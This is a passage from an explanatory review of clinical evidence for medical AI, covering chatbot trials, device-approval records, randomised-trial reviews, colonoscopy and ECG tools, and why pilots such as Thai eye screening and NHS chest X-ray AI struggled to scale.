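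This is one of the strongest results for any medical chatbot because it compares the chatbot with a real treatment. But most of the students were not very ill. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to analyze the same trial, gives average starting scores of 7.9 out of 27 for depression and 7.4 out of 21 for anxiety, both in the mild range. The trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. Only 64% of the students completed the assessment at three months, and those who stopped answering may have fared differently. The chatbot also had a human support team on call day and night, which stepped in when the software detected signs of acute distress (EurekAlert!). The results may therefore not apply to a chatbot without such a team.

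An earlier American trial reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025)). That figure is the change from the start of the trial, and many people with depression improve over a few weeks anyway, so the chatbot's own effect must be smaller.

Other trials found no benefit. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, patients in London who were waiting for NHS therapy received a chatbot called Wysa or nothing extra. Depression scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial had only 76 patients and lost 30 of them, so it could not have detected a modest effect. Only 99 of the 625 invited patients agreed to take part.

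In late 2026, a trial found that giving pregnant women and new mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year (Yesil (2026), *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*; Shroff (2026), *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*). The Israeli students, by contrast, had asked for psychological support, and people who seek help are more likely to use a chatbot and to benefit from it. Offering one to a whole group of patients is closer to what a health service would do, and the TRICORDER trial of AI stethoscopes had already shown that such an offer can have little effect.

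### Are the studies out of date?

Most of these trials tested models that their developers had replaced by the time the results appeared. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published them in February 2026. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. The cardiologist Eric Topol observes that this lets enthusiasts blame any disappointing result on an old and weak model. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, he challenges them to prove their claim with a trial and publish the result quickly as a preprint.

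The objection is strongest where the model performed poorly. On the treatment decisions that Brodeur and colleagues tested, scores rose from 42% with GPT-4 to 89% with o1-preview, so doctors who use a newer model can get much better advice. The models in Bean's study chose the right action only 56% of the time even when given all the facts, and a better model would probably have led some participants to better choices.

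The argument that better models will improve results is weaker where the old model already knew the answer. Given the full scenario, the models in Bean's study named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so a perfect model could add only about five points. The participants' rate was 60 points lower. In Kenya, the advice in the red alerts was already mostly sound, but clinicians followed only a fifth of it completely. Reiter notes in *AI for Healthcare* that an AI scribe in 2022 cut the time spent writing reports by 9%, about as much as Nabla did in the UCLA trial, although the underlying models had improved enormously in between. Clinicians still had to check what the software had written.

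A newer model could also improve the interaction with patients by prompting them for symptoms they forgot to mention and naming one likely condition instead of several. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between the medical knowledge in the model and what users get out of it. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models do not reliably revise their conclusions as new evidence about a patient comes in. This is discouraging because a conversation requires such revision.

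The few recent trials with patients are inconclusive. In a study of Google's medical chatbot, 98 patients at one hospital told it their medical history while a doctor watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations (Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026)). Even if about 3% of conversations were dangerous, there would be none in a sample of 98 about one time in 20. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

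Hwang and Lee (*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, 2026) randomised 45 South Korean dialysis patients to a chatbot that used their own clinical data, a general chatbot or standard care. After four weeks, patients with the personalised chatbot had fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than patients with the general chatbot, but did not differ significantly from those receiving standard care. The trial ran in late 2025 and still used GPT-4o, which had outperformed three other models in the researchers' own tests.

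Trials large enough to detect a reduction in deaths or hospital admissions will be slow. Agweyu and colleagues saw fewer treatment failures than they had planned for, and simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend their trial. They describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time, because newer versions of the model are likely to reason better.

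## What trials and device records show across the field

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult is unusual among studies of medical AI because its main outcome was how patients fared. Several teams have assessed how rare such studies are by reviewing device records, randomised trials and the literature on language models. Most published trials report success, but very few measure death, serious illness or quality of life.

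### Trials behind authorised devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched PubMed for the name and maker of each of the 1,357 devices, combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries, the public documents that describe cleared devices. They then looked for papers that cited those numbers and read each trial's registry entry by hand.

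| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Paper in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome centred on patients | 3 | 0.2% |

The search could have missed some trials. A 510(k) summary dates from the clearance, so it cannot list a trial that began later, and some summaries were not available in full. The researchers used only the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, while European teams may register elsewhere. Searching by product name would also miss a paper that named only the algorithm. The researchers also overcounted prospective trials, since four of the 34 appear as retrospective in their own table. The true number of devices with patient-centred trials is probably higher than three, but even 30 would be only about 2% of the total.

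Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial, compared with 12 of the 126 cardiology devices. Part of this difference is reasonable, since some radiology software only sharpens a scan or measures an organ, and nobody would run a mortality trial for that. The researchers did not separate such software from programs that suggest a diagnosis, or compare AI devices with non-AI devices, many of which also reach the market without trials.

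Of the 34 trials, 25 had 500 participants or fewer, and 23 took place only in the United States. Companies sponsored 32 of them. In 28, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate measure.

Two earlier analyses looked at what the FDA's public documents reported about each device's testing. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered 903 devices listed by August 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared by 2023. Their percentages look similar to those of Abulibdeh and colleagues, but the denominators differ.

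| Analysis | Devices | What it counted | Share as reported | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 34 with registered trials | 2.5% of all devices | 2.5% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 12 with randomised studies | 2.4% of the 505 with a clinical study | 1.3% |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 6 with randomised trials | 1.6% of the 368 with study details | 0.9% |

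The documents for 218 of the 903 devices stated that the manufacturer had done no clinical performance study. The documents for another 180 did not say whether one had been done.

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that devices with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The link may not be causal, since careless manufacturers may both document less and build worse products. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 950 devices, in which 6% had a recall and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. These early recalls suggest that some faults appear soon after hospitals start using a device, so testing in ordinary care might have caught them.

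### What randomised trials report

Published trials give a much more favourable picture. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found 54 randomised trials of AI in routine or near-routine care, published up to January 2026. They classed 40 (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. They excluded studies confined to radiology, and the 54 do not include MASAI.

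| What the AI does | Trials | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises patterns in images, video or signals | 17 | 11 or 12 |
| Predicts risks or advises clinicians | 15 | 11 |
| Talks to patients or adapts a programme to them | 22 | 19 |

The positive trials in the table add up to 41 or 42 rather than 40, so the reviewers apparently sorted some trials inconsistently. They also considered the trial authors' own interpretations when deciding whether a result was positive, which may have favoured AI.

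Conversational and adaptive systems had the highest success rate, but their trials were also the weakest. The reviewers judged only two of the 22 trials to be at low risk of bias and nine to be at high risk, mostly because participants knew which treatment they had, reported their own symptoms or dropped out. In a Spanish trial of a chatbot for smokers, 64.7% of those who followed the trial plan had stopped smoking after a year, compared with 40.0% in the control group. When the researchers counted everyone they had randomised, the figures fell to 27.5% and 15.0%, which reduced the gain from almost 25 percentage points to 12.5.

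When systems that advise clinicians failed to improve care, the software itself had often worked as intended. In an American trial covering 288,832 clinical interactions, software found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records as usual practice did. Clinicians accepted 22.1% of its alerts, and the quality of later care did not measurably improve. In Denmark, a model analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers who saw its alerts often ignored them. They recognised 93.7% of arrests, compared with 90.5% for dispatchers without the alerts, a difference that could be due to chance.

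Earlier reviews reached similar totals. *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* covered 65 trials of prediction tools up to October 2020, only 11 of which used deep learning. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) found 39 trials up to July 2021. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025) found 19 trials in primary care. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found 31 cardiovascular trials, including TRICORDER.

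| Review | Trials | Positive | Low risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | 39 | 77% | 21% |
| *Reporting Quality* (primary care) | 19 | 58% | not available |
| Ong and colleagues (cardiovascular) | 31 | 71% | 23% |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | 54 | 74% | 30% |

Some trials appear in more than one of these reviews, so the agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it seems. The figure for primary care is lower because only 11 of 19 trials there were positive, but 19 trials are too few to show that AI does worse in that setting.

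### Why positive trials and little proven benefit go together

A trial is positive if the AI group did better on the main outcome, and researchers usually choose one that the software affects directly, such as scan time or the number of diagnoses. In the review by Ong and colleagues, all six trials whose main outcome was procedure or scan time found that AI saved time. Only three of the review's 31 trials had a main outcome that the reviewers considered a hard clinical endpoint, such as death or a new stroke. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a 2026 review, notes that only a third of the trials that Lam and colleagues collected reported whether patients responded to treatment.

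Short follow-up also limits what trials can show. Median follow-up in the 54 trials was about 12 weeks. A diabetes app can lower blood sugar in that time, but a trial would need years to show whether it prevents kidney failure.

The 65 early trials had a median size of 435 patients, and about half took place at a single hospital, as did more than half of the trials that Lam and colleagues found. A hospital that runs its own trial often has staff who want the software to work and engineers who can fix it. Single-hospital trials are becoming less common, at least in cardiology, where 18 of the 31 trials had several centres.

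Publication bias probably inflates the success rate too. Suppose that 50 of 100 trials succeed and the other 50 find no effect. If journals publish all 50 successes but only 17 of the others, about 75% of the published trials will be positive. The real size of the bias is unknown. Ong and colleagues could not test for it because they had too few trials of each outcome. Of the 34 trials in the device records, only 12 had posted results, but some of the rest may still have been running.

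The literature shows little patient benefit mainly because so few trials have measured it, not because most tools failed a proper test. All three cardiovascular trials with hard endpoints found a benefit, though three is a small sample and researchers may choose such endpoints only when they are confident.

### Mass production: language models and COVID-19

Studies of language models have multiplied faster than trials of any other medical AI. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, more than three a day. The review used a language model to sort the studies. This can misclassify individual papers but should not change the overall proportions much.

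| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Data from real patients | 1,048 | 23% |
| Prospective randomised trials, among those with real patient data | 19 | 0.4% of all studies |

Many of the 1,048 studies probably used stored records and did not affect anyone's care. At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30. Models did better than people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the human participants had. That rate is much lower than headlines about exam scores suggest, although many of the models are now several generations old.

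Medicine had already seen a similar rush from early 2020, when researchers began building models to diagnose COVID-19 from chest images or predict who would become seriously ill. Wynants and colleagues kept a running review of these models in the *BMJ*. By its 2022 update, they had found 731 new models or validations in 412 studies. Of these, 606 predicted either who would catch the disease or what would happen to infected patients. They judged 545 of the 606 to be at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and only 29 at low risk. The most common faults were too few patients (408 models) and inadequate checks of performance (338).

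Models usually performed worse on data other than the original. Among the studies at low risk of bias, the C index, which is closely related to the AUROC, ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 during model development and from 0.56 to 0.78 when other researchers validated models on new patients.

Models that read chest images did worse. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, started from 2,212 papers and preprints published in 2020 and examined the 62 that met basic standards of quality. They concluded that none of those models was fit for clinical use. Many of the problems came from the data:

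- Some teams took their healthy or pneumonia images from a collection of scans of young children, while their COVID-19 images came from adults. A model could then score well by telling children from adults.
- Public collections often combined images from other public collections under a new name. The same image could therefore be in both the training data and the test data, so the model had already seen some of the answers.
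- Images of ill and healthy people came from different hospitals, with different scanners and labels. Models could learn to recognise the hospital.
- Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients lying down, so a model could learn a patient's position instead of the signs of disease in the lungs.

A radiologist would probably have noticed at once that the chests were children's. But the developers often had little time and no clinical partner, and the images were free to download. The test data had the same flaws, so high accuracy on it looked like success.

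Wynants and colleagues found a few models that predicted adequately, including the British QCovid and ISARIC4C Deterioration models. Researchers built QCovid on the records of about six million adults, and in February 2021 the British government used it to identify about 1.7 million more people who should shield from infection. The useful models drew on large sets of ordinary health records, unlike the fashionable image models, which mostly used whatever images were available.

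### Colonoscopy: more polyps, uncertain benefit

AI-assisted colonoscopy has been tested in many good trials, but there is little evidence about its effect on cancer. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over many years. Doctors miss some of them, so the software draws a box around anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe four trials that measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma.

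| Trial | Patients | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues, Italy | 685 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Su and colleagues, China | 623 | 28.9% | 16.5% |
| Gong and colleagues, China | 704 | 16% | 8% |
| Ahmad and colleagues, Britain | 614 | 71.4% | 65.0% |

The British result was not statistically significant. Most of those patients had already had a positive stool test, so many had adenomas that doctors could find with or without AI. In two other trials, patients had two colonoscopies in a row, one with AI and one without. Doctors who used AI first missed 13.9% of adenomas in one trial and 15.5% in the other, compared with 40.0% and 32.4% for those who started without it.

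A meta-analysis in *Annals of Internal Medicine* (Soleymanjahi et al., 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy with about 36,000 patients. Doctors using AI found an adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. The evidence that AI helps doctors find polyps is therefore about as solid as any in medical AI.

The argument that AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancer relies on observational research. A large American study published in 2014 found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer between colonoscopies. If AI had the same effect, an eight-point increase would mean about a fifth fewer of these cancers. But doctors with high detection rates are probably also more careful in other ways, such as removing polyps completely, which the software does not help with. Most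 of the extra polyps are also small. In the pooled trials, doctors found advanced growths, which are the most likely to become cancer, in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without. They also removed more harmless polyps with AI.

No trial has followed patients long enough to measure AI's effect on cancer rates, so researchers have used simulations. Modelling for a 2025 *BMJ* guideline estimated that AI would prevent about 11 cancers and two deaths over ten years for every 10,000 people screened. More than 600 extra people, or over 50 for every cancer prevented, would need repeat colonoscopies because doctors had found polyps that call for surveillance. Each repeat colonoscopy takes time and money and carries a small risk of bleeding or a torn bowel.

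The guideline panel made a weak recommendation against routine use, meaning that it expected most well-informed patients to decline AI but accepted that some would reasonably choose it. Someone who fears cancer far more than another colonoscopy, for example, could defensibly do so. The same year, the American Gastroenterological Association reviewed much the same evidence and made no recommendation for or against. The two groups differed mostly on how much weight to give a small, uncertain benefit and a more certain burden.

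Doctors may also become worse at finding polyps without AI after they start using it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the centres adopted AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

The six-point fall is nearly as large as the gain from AI in the pooled trials. Doctors who expect a box to appear on the screen may search less actively when it is missing. However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and the mix of patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have changed. The doctors were also experienced, so the study provides no evidence on trainees who have never worked without the software. The result needs confirmation, but it matters for any hospital where the software is sometimes unavailable.

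### Electrocardiograms and other trials that measured patients' health

AI reading of ECGs has produced some of the best randomised evidence. Hospitals record ECGs anyway, so the software adds little work. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* found 11 prospective trials.

Most of these trials measured a step in care. In a Taiwanese trial with 43,234 patients, AI that recognised a major type of heart attack on the ECG shortened the time from arrival to the opening of the blocked artery by 14 minutes. In another, with 520 patients, doctors who had the AI's reading diagnosed atrial fibrillation more often and prescribed more anticoagulants, which prevent strokes (hazard ratio 1.85). Neither result directly shows better health, but other trials have proved that these treatments work, so a benefit to patients is much more likely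 than it is from finding an extra polyp.

AI can improve detection without more tests. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a Taiwanese trial of alerts for weak hearts, doctors ordered heart scans for about 17% of patients in both groups. According to Taj and colleagues, 34.2% of scans confirmed a weak heart with the alerts, compared with 20.2% without them, so the software helped doctors choose whom to scan.

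Ong and colleagues pooled four trials of AI for detecting heart failure and found no clear effect (risk ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 2.14). Results differed sharply between trials, mainly because of TRICORDER. Without it, the ratio was 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85). TRICORDER's result may differ more because of its design than its algorithm, since it counted diagnoses among all registered patients, while the other trials enrolled patients who had a test.

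The Taiwanese trial of death warnings made death its main outcome, which none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had done, as Topol noted in *When medical AI is lifesaving*. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a hazard ratio of 0.83 for death within 90 days, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true effect could be anything from a 30% reduction in deaths to almost no reduction. Most of the benefit was among patients whose ECG the software had classed as high-risk, where the ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). These are the patients an alert ought to help, which makes the result more believable. But the same 39 doctors treated patients in both groups, and doctors cannot learn what is wrong from a warning that someone is likely to die, so it is unclear which treatments made the difference. This is the only ECG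 trial in Ong and colleagues' review with death as its main outcome, and an effect this close to the limit of significance needs a second trial.

Two other cardiovascular trials measured hard endpoints. One randomised 357 patients with persistent atrial fibrillation to standard ablation, which destroys the tissue that triggers the irregular rhythm, or to ablation in which AI picked out additional areas to treat. The irregular rhythm returned far less often with AI over the next 12 months (hazard ratio 0.30). The other was a cluster-randomised trial of 21,603 Chinese patients with acute stroke. Hospitals with an AI system that analysed brain images and advised on treatment had 26% fewer new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease within three months (95% confidence interval 7% to 42%).

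The stroke system combined image analysis with reminders of recommended treatment, and the trial compared the whole package with usual care, so the reminders alone might have produced part of the effect. Ong and colleagues pooled this trial with two smaller ones of AI that reads heart scans and estimated about 11 fewer major cardiovascular events per 1,000 patients. They rated the certainty of that estimate as low, and the reduction was no longer statistically significant when they removed any one of the three trials.

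## Why successful pilots often fail to scale

A pilot is a small, time-limited deployment, usually with extra staff, training and attention. A tool that does well under those conditions can still fall out of use once a hospital has to run it without that support, or stall when a health service tries to introduce it everywhere. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a review for an American Medical Association meeting, reports that roughly 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use. The figure appears to come from a single article, so the true share could be quite different. There is better evidence on why pilots fail than on how often they do.

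### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if not treated in time. Screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer those with signs of damage to a specialist. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported in *JAMA* that a deep learning system trained on about 128,000 retinal photographs could identify the cases that needed referral. Its AUROC was 0.99 on two sets of stored images. At a threshold chosen for high sensitivity, it caught 97.5% of these cases in one set and 96.1% in the other, with a specificity of about 93%.

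Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so it had good reason to want such a system. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All the images were clear enough to assess, so the test provided little evidence of how the system would handle blurred or dark photographs.

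Google researchers then watched nurses use the system, visiting 11 Thai clinics over eight months (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). Before the system arrived, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for a reply. The software could give a result while the patient was still there.

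The eye-screening software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and, to avoid wrong answers, set it to reject any photograph below a certain quality. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse believed the eye was healthy, and could lose a day's work. Rejecting a poor image in a laboratory has no such consequence. Some nurses also lost time retaking or editing photographs. The system had to upload each image to remote servers, and one nurse with a slow connection could screen only ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

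The team changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' records, which spared patients unnecessary travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). These reviews used some of the specialist time that the software was supposed to save.

The algorithm itself performed well in Thai clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020, apparently in the study that ran alongside Beede's fieldwork. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, so these results come from a more closely supervised service than most clinics could provide. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor vision, which is a lot of referrals for a country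 short of ophthalmologists.

In 2024 Google licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand, which aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. The companies still had to seek local regulatory approval. Google reported that the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide by then. The Thai partner, Perceptra, plans one million screenings over the decade, enough to screen less than 2% of the country's more than six million people with diabetes each year.

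### Patients and data that differ from the training set

Models often lose accuracy outside the hospitals that supplied their training data, and the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely even within one network. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola et al., 2026) cites a systematic review in which only about 10% of clinical prediction models had undergone external validation. A hospital that installs one of the others is the first to test it externally, often without knowing it.

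Some models stay accurate on new patients. EyeArt, another eye-screening system, had a pooled sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81% across 17 studies with 162,695 examinations, and its accuracy was similar across rich and poor countries and different cameras (Eyes On Eyecare (2025)). One likely reason is that retinas look much the same everywhere, whereas hospital records also reflect local habits of ordering tests and writing notes. However, the published studies may leave out the clinics with the worst light and the slowest internet.

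### Poor fit with the rest of the patient's care

Software can speed up one step without getting the patient treated any sooner. A British GP who suspects a lung problem often orders a chest X-ray first. A radiologist reports on it, and a suspicious result leads to a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. The LungIMPACT trial tested whether AI could shorten this process by moving abnormal-looking X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues analysed 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. The software reordered the queue only on randomly chosen days. The reporting times in the first row come from UCLH (2026), the London trust that led the trial.

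| Median time from X-ray to | Queue reordered by AI | Usual queue |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the X-ray report came clearly sooner. The 13 hours saved are about 1% of the 46 days that patients usually waited for a diagnosis, so faster reporting could have mattered only if hospitals had arranged the next steps immediately, which they seldom did. NHS guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but hospitals carried out only 477 scans that quickly during the trial. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. Woznitza and colleagues advise hospitals not to use AI to prioritise X-rays requested by British GPs.

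Radiologists could see the AI's findings on every day of the trial, so it did not test the software as a second reader. For 53 patients with lung cancer, the AI flagged the X-ray but the radiologist reported no abnormality. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the AI and the radiologist both found an abnormality. Some of the 53 might have been diagnosed earlier if a doctor had followed up the AI's finding, though the AI also flagged many X-rays that needed no action.

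### Too many alerts

Duke University's two hospitals introduced automatic alerts based on the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Amusa and colleagues describe a study of 85,322 patients there, about half of them admitted after the launch. The system sent 175,357 alerts, or roughly four for each of these later patients, and some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. The rate of death or transfer to intensive care did not fall significantly at either hospital.

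This score is a simple sum without machine learning, but nurses would probably respond the same way to a learned model that interrupted them as often. In the other studies that Amusa and colleagues reviewed, staff overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. A pilot can hide the problem because it usually tests one new alert on staff who know they are being watched. In wider use, each new tool adds its alerts to those from all the others. San Diego's COMPOSER avoided this by rarely alerting each nurse.

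### Losing the pilot's extra staff

Trials also provide staff whom hospitals would otherwise have to find themselves. In LungIMPACT, the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, about 30% of the total. Expert readers reviewed these disagreements and found something that needed action in 24%. A hospital that used the software as a safety net would have to pay for a similar number of second looks, about three-quarters of which would lead to no action.

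A correct prediction is useless if nobody has time to act on it. Duke's hospitals used Epic's readmission model to list patients likely to return after discharge, but case managers could arrange extra help for only about a quarter of them.

The NHS hospitals that introduced AI for chest X-rays had to manage the project with their own staff. Some trusts seconded data managers, IT specialists or clinicians, often on top of their usual work, and their inexperience sometimes delayed the launch, according to Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026).

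Most of this evidence is indirect, because researchers rarely study the same tool at the same site before and after the extra staff leave. The AI stethoscope trial provides more direct evidence, since most of its practices had a single training session and had largely stopped using the device within a year.

### Procurement, contracts and IT

The same NHS programme is the best-documented example of how long buying and installing AI can take. In 2023 NHS England provided £21 million for 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, grouped in 12 regional networks, to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with staff and suppliers, observation of 57 meetings and other activities, and close study of three networks.

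| | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at some sites |
| Trusts using the tools in November 2024 | – | 24 of 66 |
| Trusts using the tools in June 2025 | – | 43 of 66 |

In June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 35% of the trusts were still not using the tools. None of the main delays concerned the software's accuracy. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some of the staff choosing between them doubted they knew enough about AI to tell them apart. Losing suppliers disputed the decisions, in some cases with legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so either one trust signed for all of them or each did its own paperwork.

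Installation then had to start almost from scratch at each hospital. Trusts used different systems for storing and reporting scans, so engineers often had to repeat the connection work. Many trusts accepted only their own safety and data-protection forms, and some approval committees met infrequently. One network had already given its trusts the same IT and avoided much of this duplication. Another decided to standardise its systems as part of the programme, which may help with later tools but delayed this one. The pressure on hospitals that had led the NHS to buy AI also slowed its introduction, because the staff installing it were busy with winter patients.

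Buyers could not assume that evidence for one product applied to another. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a 2026 comparison of commercial devices that read chest X-rays for lung cancer. The devices often flagged different patients, and some that found more tumours than radiologists also raised many more false alarms.

In June 2026, three months after the LungIMPACT results, ministers promised £20 million to bring AI for chest X-rays to every English trust by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology "proven" and says that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, whereas the most complex cases previously took eight. Analysis time is a process outcome, and the two figures may not be comparable. LungIMPACT also found faster reporting, but no faster diagnosis.

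The Nuffield Trust evaluation, published in the same month as LungIMPACT, found mixed results in the first wave of hospitals. X-rays with suspected cancer were more likely than less urgent ones to get a report within 24 hours. The number of patients followed up rose in some trusts and fell in others. Results were better in hospitals with enough CT capacity, which fits LungIMPACT's finding that the main delays come after the X-ray.

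### No payment, or no saving for the buyer

A hospital that pays for an AI tool does not always receive the benefit. In the NHS evaluation, costs were slightly lower with AI than before, but the gain in patients' health was negligible, and the records of hospitals' installation spending had notable gaps. A finance director could reasonably see little reason to extend such a contract.

Payment helped spread computer-aided detection for mammograms, but it does not always lead to wide use. Since January 2021, American clinics have had a billing code for eye screening in which software reads the photograph without a doctor. US claims data cited by Eyes On Eyecare show that clinics used the code for 3,440 of 154,136 diabetic eye imagings, or 2.2%. The data miss any software-read screening that clinics did not bill under this code.

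The low uptake is striking because the need is large and the evidence is fairly good. In an American cohort study, fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had eye imaging of any kind, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*. Three AI screening systems have FDA clearance. The first, LumineticsCore, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial with 900 primary care patients (Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*). The randomised trial in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) found the benefit stated in its title. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins, linked the software to more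 at-risk patients reaching an eye clinic, but the comparison was not randomised.

A family practice that wants to offer AI screening for diabetic eye disease needs a retinal camera, someone to operate it and a place to refer patients. If it sees only a few diabetic patients a day, the fees may not cover the cost, and any savings from preventing blindness go to patients and insurers years later. A study of uptake in the United States also cited poor awareness, cost-effectiveness and integration as barriers.

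Other tools are replaced by something cheaper or more convenient. In November 2026, *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) listed products that technology chiefs at American health systems were dropping, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras at Renown Health that used AI to detect falls. Patients had ignored some of the products, and Epic's records system had made others redundant. A hospital has little reason to pay a separate supplier, and maintain a separate connection, for something its records system now does. The list does not show how common regret is, because it leaves out the tools that hospitals kept. Hospitals can also lose tools when suppliers fail. One NHS trust had to stop using its chest X-ray software when the company went bankrupt.

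LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026), which announces a white paper by LSE Health and the World Economic Forum, attributes the problem partly to the people who buy AI. They do not bear the consequences of choosing badly, and they tend to measure what is easiest to count, such as minutes saved or visits added. Clinical leaders at major American health systems seem to share the concern. *Health systems invest billions in AI* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that they think investment is outpacing strategic discipline.

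### No monitoring after launch

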